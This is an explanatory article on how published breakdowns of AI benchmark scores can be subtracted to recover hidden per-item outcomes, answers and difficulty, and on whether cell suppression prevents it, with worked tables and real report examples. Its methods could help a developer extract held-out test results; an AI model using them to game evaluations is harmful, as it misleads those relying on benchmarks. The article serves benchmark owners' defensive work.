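# Differencing attacks on benchmark breakdowns, and whether cell suppression can stop them

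## What is a sliced benchmark report, and what is a held-out set meant to keep secret?

An AI benchmark is a fixed collection of questions or tasks that evaluators use to measure and compare AI systems. Each question or task is an *item*. The benchmark's owner grades every response against a *reference answer*, and the result, pass or fail, is the system's *outcome* on that item. Many owners keep the text and answers of some items private, and these items form the *held-out set*.

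Benchmark owners rarely publish only one score per system. They also break the score down by subject, question format, difficulty or type of hazard. These partial results add up, so the passes in biology, chemistry and physics sum to the passes overall. A reader can therefore sometimes subtract published figures from one another to work out a figure that the owner left out, which statisticians call *differencing*. National statistical offices have guarded against it for decades, because their tables of people and businesses add up in the same way. One of their standard defences is to leave some cells blank. How well this would work for a benchmark owner depends on what the owner has to hide, and from whom.

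### Why owners hold items back

Developers train AI systems on text that they gather in bulk from the web. A benchmark item that appears on a web page can end up in that text, and a system trained on it may later answer the item from recall. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning through the questions and the other by seeing the answer key beforehand. Someone who sees only an AI system's score likewise cannot tell whether it reflects reasoning or recall, and usually cannot inspect the training data to find out.

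When one research group made an unpublished counterpart to a well-known arithmetic test, some model families scored up to 13 percent lower on it than on the original. Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) cite that result in *NitiBench+* to explain why they will never publish the 500 test items in their Thai law benchmark.

Comparisons within newer benchmarks are harder to interpret. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a test of how well AI systems use software tools, has 500 public tasks and 500 private ones. Most systems scored higher on the public tasks, by as much as 9.6 percentage points, but the paper treats the gaps as a signal to monitor, not as evidence of memorisation. In *AusClinBench* (2026), a benchmark on Australian clinical policy, systems scored an average of 3.8 points lower on the 30 public items than on the 112 held-out ones. The public items were probably too new for any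 tested system to have trained on them, so the difference more likely comes from how the questions happened to be split. A gap of a few points is weak evidence of leakage in either direction. Owners hold items back mostly as a precaution, because nobody can make an item secret again once it has spread.

The precaution is now common enough to affect the main rankings. In September 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the weight of private, held-out tests in its index of AI systems to 40% to make the index harder for developers to game. Akarajaradwong and colleagues report that the weight had reached 60% by November.

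Angulo and colleagues distinguish five ways that answers can reach a system illegitimately. Holding items out, even if they stay completely secret, prevents only one of these, the presence of the items themselves in training data. A system may still have been trained on the document from which the owner wrote an item, or it may find the answer on the web during the test.

### Why owners publish slices anyway

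A *slice* is a subset of items for which the owner reports a separate score, such as all the chemistry items. *Rigor in AI* (2025) argues that aggregate scores hide rare phenomena and the places where a system tends to fail, and it counts breakdowns among the practices that make reporting rigorous. A hospital choosing a system wants the score on medical items. An auditor wants to check whether a good overall result depends on a few easy subjects, and a safety team may care far more about one category of hazard than about the rest of the test. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) proposes letting users of a leaderboard, a public ranking of systems, slice the results interactively according to their own priorities.

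Slices can reveal very large differences. Kyriazi, Kasoura and Prokopidis (2026), in *Pass or Fail?*, tested four systems on Greek school and university entrance exams. On the public mathematics questions for school entrance, the system Qwen3-32B scored 88.91% when it had to write out an answer and 52.09% when it had to pick one. Part of that gap may come from grading, because another AI system marked the written answers while the closed questions required an exact match. A teacher who saw only a combined mathematics score could not tell that the results differed by format.

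Slicing is now routine for held-out sets as well as public ones. Akarajaradwong and colleagues rank 33 systems on their 500 held-out items and report each system's score in 17 domains of law, with 29 or 30 items in each. They advise readers who need one domain to use that domain's score rather than the overall score. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes AutomationBench-AA, a set of 657 private office tasks. Each task belongs to exactly one of six business domains, so the domain slices don't overlap. The slices by software application do overlap, because a task can involve several applications and count towards the score of each.

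When an owner slices scores by two variables at once, the result is a table. A *cell* is the smallest group formed by crossing the variables, such as chemistry items with a figure. A *margin* is the total for a row, a column, or the whole table. Cells shrink quickly as variables are added. Kyriazi and colleagues hold back 222 items from the university entrance exams and list how many fall into each combination of ten subjects and three formats. The cell for biology questions that call for a short constrained answer contains one item, and the corresponding cell in computer science contains two. They publish scores for this private set by format only, so neither cell has its own published score.

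### Five things that could leak

The "test" that an owner wants to protect covers five separate things, and a published score has very different implications for each.

A held-out set most obviously keeps the text of its items secret, but a reference answer can also be secret when the question is public. For CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics problems, Artificial Analysis lists only the solutions among its held-out data.

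Whether an item is in the set matters most when its text already exists elsewhere. The Thai benchmark consists of real court decisions, and a developer who knew which ones were in it could train on exactly those, which is presumably one reason the owners withhold the items' identifiers along with the text. Kyriazi and colleagues keep their prepared files private, but their choice of questions is not much of a secret. They built their benchmarks from publicly available exam papers and name the years they withhold, 2019 for the schools and 2026 for the universities, so anyone can look up the papers the private items come from.

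A held-out set is also meant to keep secret a system's outcome on any single item. That outcome is one bit of information on its own, and the damage from revealing it depends on what else the reader knows.

The fifth is the item's difficulty, which evaluators often compute from outcomes. In *FinExam-10K*, Lin, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran 17 systems on 10,198 finance questions, 5,088 of them held out. For each question, they averaged two shares of correct answers, one among ten systems that companies serve online and one among seven that the researchers ran themselves. A question is Easy if the average is at least two thirds, Hard if it is one third or less, and Medium otherwise. If six of the ten and two of the seven answer correctly, the shares are 0.60 and 0.29, their average is about 0.44, and the question is Medium. A reader who somehow obtained all 17 outcomes on a held-out question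 could work out its label without reading the question. NIST, the US standards institute, likewise estimated item difficulty from the results of 22 systems on three benchmarks, using a more elaborate statistical model.

Of these five, only outcomes enter a published accuracy. Write *y* for the outcome on an item, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The accuracy on a slice *S* is then

accuracy(*S*) = (sum of *y* over the items in *S*) ÷ (number of items in *S*).

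To compute a sliced report, the owner needs only the outcomes and the labels that assign items to slices. The items' text and reference answers are used earlier, in grading, and don't enter this calculation. Subtracting one accuracy from another can therefore reveal outcomes and, from the outcomes of many systems, an item's difficulty. To infer an item's text, its answer or its presence in the set from an outcome, a reader needs knowledge from outside the report.

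Percentages do little to hide the outcomes if the item counts are public. The private set for Greek school entrance contains 51 closed questions, and Kyriazi and colleagues report 64.71% on them for the system KriKri-8B. The only whole number of passes that fits is 33. Some benchmarks give grades instead of a pass or fail, such as the Thai one, which uses marks from 0 to 10. The same formula applies to these, with the mark in place of *y*.

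### Two kinds of reader

A *passive reader*, such as a customer, a journalist or a rival company, has only the published figures and general knowledge to work from.

A *submitting developer* sees the same figures and can also have their own systems scored on the held-out set. Leaderboards need these developers because a ranking without new entrants soon becomes outdated. Governments have begun to offer similar services. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a US programme that scores AI systems on test data they have not seen in advance. The developer's advantage is that they can change a system, have it scored again and compare the two reports. Companies already do this kind of repeated testing. Akarajaradwong and colleagues cite an audit of Chatbot Arena, a popular public ranking, which found companies testing dozens of private variants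 and publishing the best result. As far as the audit shows, those companies wanted a high rank, but the same access would help someone who wanted to learn about the test items.

### Where the rules for hiding cells come from

Statistical disclosure control is the set of methods statistical offices use to reduce the risk that their publications reveal something about a particular person, household or business. Bujnowska (2024) notes in *Statistical Disclosure Control* that these methods usually restrict or modify the data an office releases, and that offices are legally required to apply them. sdcTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, a chapter of the European handbook on the subject, gives the example of a region with a single mining company. If the office publishes the region's mining turnover, a neighbouring competitor can learn that company's turnover.

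In a benchmark report, the item corresponds to the mining company, and its outcome to the company's turnover. The arithmetic is similar, but whereas a company is itself harmed when a rival learns its turnover, disclosing an item's outcome harms the benchmark's owner, who may have to retire the item. Akarajaradwong and colleagues keep 672 further items in reserve to replace their test set if it ever leaks.

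### A table of 40 items

As an example, a small invented benchmark has a held-out set of 40 items in three subjects. Each item is either text only or includes a figure. The owner has scored one system, and the table shows how many items the system passed out of the total in each group.

| | Text | Figure | Both formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 9 of 12 (75.0%) | 3 of 6 (50.0%) | 12 of 18 (66.7%) |
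| Chemistry | 8 of 11 (72.7%) | 1 of 1 (hidden) | 9 of 12 (75.0%) |
| Physics | 4 of 5 (80.0%) | 2 of 5 (40.0%) | 6 of 10 (60.0%) |
| All subjects | 21 of 28 (75.0%) | 6 of 12 (50.0%) | 27 of 40 (67.5%) |

The cells are the six entries that combine a subject with a format. The last column and the bottom row are the margins, which meet at the overall accuracy of 67.5%. The breakdown is worth publishing because it shows that the system passes three quarters of the text items but only half of those with a figure. In physics, accuracy drops from 80% on text items to 40% on items with a figure, although with five items in each format, that is a difference of only two passes.

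The owner hides every cell with fewer than five items. Both physics cells have exactly five, so they stay in the report. The rule hides only one cell, which contains the single chemistry item with a figure. Accuracy on one item can only be 0% or 100%, so publishing it would reveal whether the model passed that item. The owner publishes the rest of the table with item counts, including the chemistry total of 9 passes in 12 items. A reader can recover the hidden result by subtracting the passes on the other 11 chemistry items from that total.

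## How can a reader compute a score that the report left out?

In the 40-item table, the chemistry total gives away the hidden cell, because 9 passes minus the 8 on text items leaves 1.

A reader could still compute the missing score if the owner had also left out the chemistry total. The system passed 6 items with a figure, 3 in biology and 2 in physics, so the remaining pass must be in chemistry. If the owner removed the total for items with a figure too, a reader could add up the five visible cells and subtract their sum, 26, from the overall total of 27. To protect the cell, the owner would also have to hide some of the safe cells around it, which statisticians call complementary suppression.

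Differencing works the same way in official statistics. sdcTools gives the example of an economic sector that produced €56,600 million, divided among three subsectors. If a statistical office hides one subsector's figure but publishes the other two, €47,600 million and €8,002 million, anyone can subtract them from the total and find that the third produced €998 million.

### Published scores as equations

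With many slices, the reader needs a more systematic method than looking for a lucky subtraction. Let *x* be the list of passes in each cell, which for the 40-item table is six numbers. Every published count is the sum of some of these numbers. A row of ones and zeros can record which cells a count includes, and subtracting one row from another shows what is left:

| | Biology text | Biology figure | Chemistry text | Chemistry figure | Physics text | Physics figure | Passes |
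|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry, both formats | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Chemistry, text | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Difference | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If *A* is the matrix made of all such rows and *b* is the list of published counts, then

*b* = *Ax*.

The last row of the table has a 1 for one cell and a 0 for every other, so it is that cell's *unit vector*. The *row space* of *A* contains every row that a reader can produce by multiplying the rows of *A* by numbers and adding the results. If a cell's unit vector lies in the row space, the reader can compute the cell exactly. Otherwise, the hidden passes could change in a way that alters this cell but leaves every published count the same, so the equations alone cannot determine the cell.

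For example, suppose the owner had published only the margins of the 40-item table. Moving one pass from chemistry text to chemistry figure, and another from biology figure to biology text, would change four cells but none of the margins, so a reader could not tell the two versions of the table apart.

Castro (2009), in *Statistical disclosure control in tabular data*, uses the same equations for any set of tables that come from the same data. Castro argues that, in theory, an office can protect such tables safely only by treating them all as one large linked table. For a national office, that table can have millions of cells, and in 2009 it was often too big for the available methods. If a benchmark report has only a few dozen cells, a reader can solve its equations on a laptop.

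### When the equations leave a range

A hidden cell that the equations don't determine still has limits. The system cannot have passed fewer than 0 items in a cell, or more items than the cell contains. For each hidden cell *j*, the reader therefore looks for the smallest and the largest value of *x*ⱼ that satisfy

*Ax* = *b* and 0 ≤ *x*ᵢ ≤ *n*ᵢ for every cell *i*,

where *n*ᵢ is the number of items in cell *i*. Linear programming, a standard method for finding the extremes of a quantity under constraints of this kind, gives both values. The range between them is the cell's *feasibility interval*.

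sdcTools illustrates this with a small table that Geurts published in 1992, in which four cells are hidden:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | hidden | hidden | 7 |
| Row 2 | hidden | hidden | 3 |
| Row 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 9 | 7 | 16 |

The two hidden cells in column 1 add up to 9 − 3 = 6, so the top left cell is at most 6. The two hidden cells in row 2 add up to 3, so the one in column 1 is at most 3. The top left cell is therefore at least 6 − 3 = 3, and its feasibility interval runs from 3 to 6.

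Each of the four whole numbers in this interval is possible, and each determines the other three missing cells. If the top left cell is 5, the cell to its right is 2, the one below it is 1, and the last is 2. Because all four cells depend on a single unknown, a reader who learns any one of them from another source can fill in the rest.

Feasibility intervals tend to be wider in tables with larger numbers. In an example from Castro, the hidden value is 40 and its interval runs from 20 to 68. The interval for a benchmark cell with six items can be no wider than 0 to 6.

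A benchmark cell also cannot have more passes than items, whereas the cells in Geurts's table are limited only by the totals. If the top left cell of his table were a slice with four items, its interval would shrink from 3–6 to 3–4. In the 40-item table, a reader can tell from the margins alone that the system passed 6 physics items. Just 5 physics items are text only, so it must have passed at least one with a figure.

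Passes are also whole numbers. In an ordinary two-way table with whole-number totals, the ends of the interval are whole numbers anyway, so this only rules out the fractions in between. It can matter much more when slices overlap, as the application slices of AutomationBench-AA do. Suppose a small benchmark has four tasks:

| Task | Email | Calendar | Spreadsheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | |
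| B | | yes | yes |
| C | yes | | yes |
| D | yes | yes | yes |

Each of the three applications uses task D and two of tasks A, B and C, and the owner reports an accuracy of 33.3% for each application, or one pass in three. Linear programming alone allows any value from 0 to 1 for D, because failing D and getting half a pass on each of A, B and C would also fit the scores. But the system can only pass or fail a task. If it had failed D, it would have passed exactly one task in each of the pairs A and B, A and C, and B and C. Each task appears in two of these pairs, so twice the number of passes would equal three, which is impossible. The system must therefore have passed D and failed the other three. A reader who knows which tasks each application uses can work out all four outcomes from the three scores.

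Several coarse breakdowns can also determine a finer one. Smith and Elliot (2008), in *A Measure of Disclosure Risk for Tables of Counts*, point out that a three-way table can sometimes be recovered exactly from its three two-way tables. A benchmark with two subjects, two formats and two levels of difficulty has eight cells. If the owner publishes every two-way table, a reader who adds one pass to any cell must change each of the other seven by one pass to keep the published totals the same, so that four cells go up and four go down. This change is impossible if it would take any cell below zero passes or above its number of questions. When both the change and its reverse are impossible, only one version of the full table fits the published ones.

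### Turning percentages back into counts

Owners usually publish percentages, but the equations above use counts. On a slice of *n* items, each additional pass raises the accuracy by 100/*n* percentage points, which is 8.3 points in the 12-item biology text cell. A rounded percentage matches at most one count if this increase is at least as large as the rounding unit. Whole percentages are therefore enough to recover the count for slices of up to 100 items, and one decimal place is enough for up to 1,000.

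Psychologists use the same fact to find mistakes in published papers. *The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) describes a test for averages of whole-number answers. The test multiplies the reported average by the number of participants, rounds to the nearest whole number, and divides by the number of participants. The result should match the reported average. In the paper's invented example, 28 people answer a question on a scale from 1 to 7, and the reported average is 5.19. A total of 145 would give 5.18 and a total of 146 would give 5.21, so 5.19 is impossible. Of the 71 recent psychology articles to which Brown and Heathers could apply the test, 36 contained at least one impossible average.

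A reader can also infer the size of a slice from its scores. Suppose the owner of the 40-item benchmark had not published item counts. The system scored 72.7% on text-only chemistry items, and a slice with fewer than 100 items can produce that score only if its item count is a multiple of 11. If many other systems' scores on this slice are also multiples of 1/11, or about 9.1 points, the slice almost certainly has 11 items.

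The same check can show that a score did not come from a single run of the full test. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks in which an AI system must fix a problem in real software. Each task is worth 0.2 points, so a score from a single full run, given to one decimal place, must end in an even digit. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot's paper about its own AI system, lists 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 73.1% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Both end in an odd digit, so either some tasks are missing or the scores are averages of several runs.

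Averaging makes counts harder to recover. Brown and Heathers show that averaging several questions per participant narrows the steps between possible averages, just as adding participants does. By the same logic, the average of five runs on 100 items moves in steps as small as those of a single run on 500 items. Even if a reader recovers the total for all five runs, they can't tell how much each run contributed. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) lists whole-number data and a known sample size as conditions for using the test.

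### A text-only score next to a full score

Many benchmarks mix questions that have images with questions that don't. Some AI systems cannot process images, so evaluators often report a separate score for the text-only questions. Anyone who also has the full score can work out the score on the image questions.

Readers can test the method on Humanity's Last Exam, a public set of difficult academic questions, because one report contains all three scores. *Kimi K2.5* gives the system's accuracy without tools as 30.1% on the full set, 31.5% on the text questions and 21.3% on the image questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, 2,158 of the 2,500 questions are text only, which leaves 342 with images.

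Both sets have too many questions for a score rounded to one decimal place to determine the exact number of passes. The full score is consistent with 752 or 753 passes, and the text score with 679 or 680. Subtracting leaves 72 to 74 passes on the image questions, or 21.1% to 21.6%. The published 21.3% corresponds to 73 passes.

For Gemini 3 Pro, a Google system used for comparison, the paper gives a score of 37.5% on the full set and, in another table, 38.4% on the text questions. It gives no image score, but the same subtraction yields 108 to 110 passes on the 342 image questions, or about 32%.

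This estimate is less certain than the one for Kimi K2.5 because the two scores may come from different runs. There are more than six text questions for every image question, so if the text score came from a second run that scored one point higher, the estimate for the image questions would be off by 6.3 points. Differencing is exact only when both published scores cover the same responses, graded the same way.

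A reader can also combine rounded scores to narrow down the counts behind them. With tools, Kimi K2.5 scored 50.2% overall, 51.8% on text and 39.8% on images. The overall score alone allows three possible counts of passes, and the text score allows two. But 39.8% of the 342 image questions can only be 136 passes, and the only possible overall and text counts that differ by 136 are 1,254 overall and 1,118 on text.

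Smith and Elliot show the same effect in a table of counts rounded to multiples of three. Each rounded count could be off by one in either direction. But the lowest possible values along one margin add up to 13, which is also the highest possible value of the overall total, so every count in that margin must be at its lowest value. An intruder can then work through the rest of the table and recover three of the four zeros that the rounding had hidden.

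### New slices from old categories

An owner can accidentally create an extra equation by drawing a category's boundaries differently in two reports. *Frequency tables*, another chapter of the European handbook, gives an example with working hours. One table shows that 6 men in an area work fewer than 20 hours a week, and another shows that 7 work fewer than 25. Together, the tables show that exactly one man works 20 to 24 hours, though neither has a category for that range.

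Difficulty labels carry the same risk. If a benchmark's owner defines hard items as those that at most 30% of systems solve, and a later report raises the limit to 33%, the two hard slices differ by a small group of items near the boundary. A reader can subtract a system's passes on the first slice from its passes on the second to get its passes on that group.

Even a remark in a blog post can supply an equation for computing a missing score. The research group Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that it keeps mostly private. At the start of 2026, the hardest level, Tier 4, had 48 private problems. OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has access to 28 of these and their solutions, while Epoch AI holds out the other 20. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 48, with 5 from the shared group and 10 from the held-out group.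 It also mentions that some AI system had already solved 11 of the 15, and that the other 4 were new.

These are two breakdowns of the same 15 passes, so they form the margins of a small table:

| | Solved before | New | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has access | not given | not given | 5 |
| Held out from OpenAI | not given | not given | 10 |
| Total | 11 | 4 | 15 |

At most 4 of the 10 passes in the held-out group can be new, so earlier systems must have solved at least 6 of those 10 problems. The feasibility interval for that cell is 6 to 10.

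A reader can also get an extra equation by already knowing some of the outcomes. Smith and Elliot consider an intruder who has information about a few people in a table and subtracts them, leaving a smaller group that is easier to learn about. A benchmark's reader can do the same with any items they can run themselves.

Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scores 38% on Tier 4, with 25% on the 28 problems that OpenAI has and 55% on the 20 it doesn't have. The percentages are rounded, but the groups are small enough to work out that the system passed 7 of the 28 and 11 of the 20, or 18 in total. Had Epoch AI published only the 38%, OpenAI could have run the system on its own 28 problems and subtracted the number of passes from 18 to get the number on the other 20. The result would be exact only if the system solved the same problems in both runs, which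 AI systems don't always do.

### Corrected versions

Benchmark owners who find a faulty item often remove it and publish new scores. A reader can then compare the old and new scores to work out whether a system passed the removed item, even though neither report gives results for single items. Suppose the system passed 27 items on the 40-item benchmark, or 67.5%, and the owner then removes one item. If the new score is 66.7%, the system passed 26 of the remaining 39 items, so it had passed the removed item. If the new score is 69.2%, it passed 27 of the 39, so it had failed the removed item.

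The subtraction isolates the score on the removed problems only if the owner changes nothing else. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* announced an update that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. The number of Tier 4 problems, including two public ones, fell from 50 in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* to 43. A reader who subtracts a system's new Tier 4 passes from its old ones cannot attribute the difference to the removed problems alone, because corrections to the remaining problems may also have changed the system's results.

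Replacing questions also makes the result less precise. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* describes a continually updated edition of that benchmark, HLE-Rolling, whose September 2026 version swaps some easy questions for harder ones from a held-out set. Even if every other question were the same, subtracting the old score from the new one would give only the passes on the added questions minus the passes on the removed ones.

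### Developers who report on part of a test

Developers sometimes run a benchmark themselves and leave out items that don't work on their computers, as has happened repeatedly with SWE-bench Verified. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* reported that GPT-4.1 completed 54.6% of the tasks, excluding 23 of the 500 because OpenAI could not run them. The announcement lists those 23 tasks by name. A reader who also had the same system's score on all 500 would know exactly which tasks the difference between the two scores covered.

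OpenAI also published a score for all 500 tasks, 52.1%, but a reader can't use it to work out how the model did on the 23 missing tasks. OpenAI counted them all as failures, so subtracting the passes on the other 477 tasks from the passes on all 500 gives zero. The 54.6% score on the 477 tasks also can't come from a single run, because 260 passes would be 54.5% and 261 would be 54.7%. Of the seven systems for which OpenAI lists a SWE-bench Verified score, only o3-mini, with 49.3%, has one that matches a whole number of passes out of 477, so OpenAI probably averaged several runs.

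A reader can do a real subtraction with another pair of scores for the same benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* says that Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks that do not run reliably on its systems. To show how little this matters, Epoch AI uses public leaderboard results to give GPT-5 Mini's score as 59.9% on all 500 tasks and 59.8% without the 16.

Neither figure is possible as stated. To one decimal place, a score on 500 tasks must end in an even digit, and the nearest possible scores on 484 tasks are 59.7% and 59.9%. If Epoch AI accidentally swapped the two figures, both are possible. GPT-5 Mini would then have passed 299 of the 500 tasks (59.8%) and 290 of the 484 (59.9%), which means it passed 9 of the 16 that Epoch AI left out. This is compatible with the same page's report that 11 of the 16 tasks had been solved in at least one run on that leaderboard.

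The two scores differ by only a tenth of a point, but the reader can still recover the number of passes among the 16 tasks, because both denominators are known and both scores come from the same results. These tasks are public, so the subtraction exposes no secret. The benchmark has also lost much of its importance. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) called it increasingly contaminated and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. But the same subtraction would work on a private set if its owner and a developer each published a score for the same run, and one score covered a few more items than the other.

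## When does a recovered score give away a test item?

A reader who recovers the hidden cell in the 40-item table learns that the system passed the only chemistry item with a figure. The reader still doesn't know the question, the system's reply or the reference answer. Accuracy scores don't include these, so the reader has to find them elsewhere.

### From a score to single outcomes

The score for a one-item cell shows whether the system passed that item, but the score for a larger cell usually shows only how many items it passed. The system passed 3 of the 6 biology items with a figure, and those 3 could be any of 20 combinations. If it had passed all 6 or none, the reader would know every outcome in the cell.

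Statisticians call this *group disclosure*, and it can happen even when the group is large. A score of 100% or 0% on a slice of 50 items reveals the result on every item. A rule that hides only cells with fewer than five items would leave both scores visible. *Frequency tables* gives the example of an area with six married residents, all of whom work full time. Anyone who knows that a resident is married learns that this person works full time, without identifying which of the six they are.

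The same can happen with a whole test. In November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed a score of 100.00% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 on ARC-AGI-3, one of the nonprofit's puzzle benchmarks. Even without a breakdown, OpenAI can conclude that its system got full marks on every task behind that score.

A score just short of 100% can reveal just as much to someone who already knows the exceptions. In the handbook's table, five of the six divorced residents work full time and one works part time. The part-time worker can tell that the other five all work full time.

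A developer is in a similar position when their system refuses to answer some items. If it refuses 5 of the 50 items in a slice, and the owner counts refusals as failures and reports 90%, the developer knows the system passed the other 45. Refusals can be very common. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, gives two scores for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18% when a weaker Claude model answered the questions Fable 5 had refused, and 55.56% when the testing company Vals AI counted the refusals as failures.

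### From an outcome to an answer

An outcome says whether the system's reply was right, so it points to the reference answer only for someone who knows the reply. How much that person learns depends on the format of the item:

| Format | If the system passed | If the system failed |
|---|---|---|
| Two options | Its reply is the answer | The other option is the answer |
| Four options | Its reply is the answer | Three options remain |
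| Free-form answer | Its reply is acceptable | Almost any other answer remains possible |

A wrong reply to an item with *m* options leaves *m* − 1 possible answers. A true-or-false item is therefore the easiest to compromise, because either a right or a wrong reply reveals the answer. With four options, a single outcome reveals the answer only if the system was right. If two systems gave different wrong replies, two options remain. A refusal scored as a failure rules out no options.

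With free-form answers, a pass shows that the grader accepted the reply, which may be worded differently from the reference answer. On a programming task, a pass shows that the code met the owner's checks but doesn't reveal what they were. A failure rules out only one of many possible replies.

Some safety tests have no reference answer, because a grader judges only whether the reply breaks a rule. The outcome is the grader's verdict on the reply, so a developer who knows the reply and its outcome can train the system to give more replies like those that passed.

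### Who already has the questions and the replies

A passive reader normally has neither. But if the questions are public and only the answers are secret, as with the physics benchmark CritPt, anyone with access to the tested system can ask it the same question, although its reply may differ.

The developer of a tested system is in a much stronger position. *AILuminate* (2025) describes how the industry consortium MLCommons runs its safety benchmark. A program sends each prompt to the system, receives the reply and passes both to a separate evaluator, which decides whether the reply violates a policy. If the system runs on its developer's servers, the prompts and replies pass through those servers, so the developer lacks only the grades, which differencing can recover.

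The developer also has to match the recovered grade to a prompt. This is easy in the 40-item table, because only one of the 40 prompts is a chemistry question with a figure. It is harder if the owner defines the slice by something the prompt doesn't show, such as how many other systems solved the item. Slices by subject and format, which are the most useful to customers, are also the easiest to match to prompts.

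An owner can avoid the exposure by running the system on isolated computers, but the developer must then hand over the system, and companies that keep their models secret are reluctant to do so. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that research on outside testing has focused on protecting companies' models and often overlooked evaluators' need for privacy.

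*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes 120 "private" tasks for final competition scoring and a separate set of 120 "semi-private" tasks that ARC Prize has sent to commercial systems over the internet. It describes the private set as free from leakage in theory, but the semi-private set as carrying some risk.

### What companies do with the prompts

Most benchmark owners have to rely on the companies' terms of service. *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026), a study of speech transcription, records the terms for its own tests in July 2026. OpenAI promised not to train on API data unless customers opted in. Google made a similar promise for paid use and kept logs for a limited period to monitor abuse. OpenAI's general description of its API mentioned abuse-monitoring logs of up to 30 days, though it listed none for the transcription service.

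A promise not to train on prompts keeps test items out of the training data, but the developer may still have a copy when the scores come out. ARC Prize publishes results within 30 days of testing a model that is already public, so a log kept for 30 days could still contain the prompts on publication day. A developer that searched the log for test items would probably be breaking its own terms, but the benchmark's owner would be unlikely to notice.

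Some owners therefore ask for more. ARC Prize requires zero data retention, meaning the company agrees not to store prompts or replies after processing them. *K-Bench* (2026), a test built from 178 user requests to a scientific AI agent, sent its tasks to nine outside companies over zero-retention connections. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), which includes private screenshots, allows only the temporary logs that a company needs to operate. The company must also agree not to train on the data, mine it or have people inspect it, and it receives only aggregate scores.

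These agreements became harder to get in June 2026, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the company would keep prompts and replies for 30 days because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags a conversation, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

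ARC Prize declined to run its private tasks on Claude Fable 5 under these terms, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Other customers objected too. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Microsoft restricted its internal use of the new models. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic announced a system that stores the logs in cloud storage the customer controls, and offered eligible customers zero retention until the system was ready. It also stated that it had never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission.

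As of November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still gives 30 days as the default retention period for its newest models, with zero retention for some customers. ARC Prize has since published scores for Claude Fable 5.2, presumably under a zero-retention exception, because ARC Prize's policy requires one.

An agreement also protects the items only if the company can keep its promise. In November 2026, Constantin's *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* reported that the security firm Dragos had put about two million traceable secrets into prompts and found that attackers had broken into three companies that host AI models. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests on to such hosts, dropped three of them and stopped listing 125 connections as zero-retention, some only as a precaution, according to its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026).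 This matters to benchmark owners because they often test openly available models through outside hosts, as ARC Prize does when a model's creator offers no API.

Items can leak before any test takes place. *norregel* (2026), a benchmark on numbers in Norwegian law, was built with help from Anthropic's coding assistant. The paper could not establish whether the setting that allows training on such sessions was on at the time, so it says only that the items are unpublished and leaves open whether a model has trained on them.

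### How much a leaked outcome is worth

On a test with 1,000 items, each item is worth 0.1 percentage points. A developer who recovers five outcomes can gain at most half a point, which is too little to change how most readers would judge a system.

The real gain is usually smaller still. A pass reveals the correct answer, but the system already gives that answer, so the developer can gain points only on items that the system failed. A failure reveals the answer only if there were two options. With four options, a developer who trains the system to pick one of the remaining three at random will get a third of the failed items right on average. With free-form answers, the gain is close to zero.

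Knowing which items a system passed can still help the developer improve its other systems. Suppose a large system scores 100% on a slice of 50 free-form items in a 1,000-item test, and a smaller system from the same developer passes only 30 of them. Training the smaller system on the larger one's replies could add up to 20 passes, or 2 percentage points on the whole test. But the developer could train on those replies without knowing the grades, and even if the large system had scored 96%, only two of the 50 replies would be wrong. Grades help most when a system passes about half the items, because many of its replies are then wrong and the replies alone don't show which.

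Direct contamination, in which the test items themselves enter the training data, can have much larger effects. *Keep Evaluation Fair* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites StarCoder-7B, a programming model whose training data included 108 problems from the APPS benchmark. Its pass rate on these was 4.9 times as high as on problems that researchers had not confirmed as leaked. The leaked problems may also have been easier, so memorisation need not explain the whole difference. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on reworded test items raised a fairly small model to the level of GPT-4. They also describe programming tests that left the correct fix in the project's version history, where the tested system could find it.

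A developer who has logged the prompts gains little from the grades, because they can pay experts or use a stronger system to answer the whole test instead of a few items. A test owner who worries about a developer's logs should therefore deal with the logs first. Hiding cells helps mainly against a developer who has the prompts but can't easily work out the answers, as with research problems that few people can solve.

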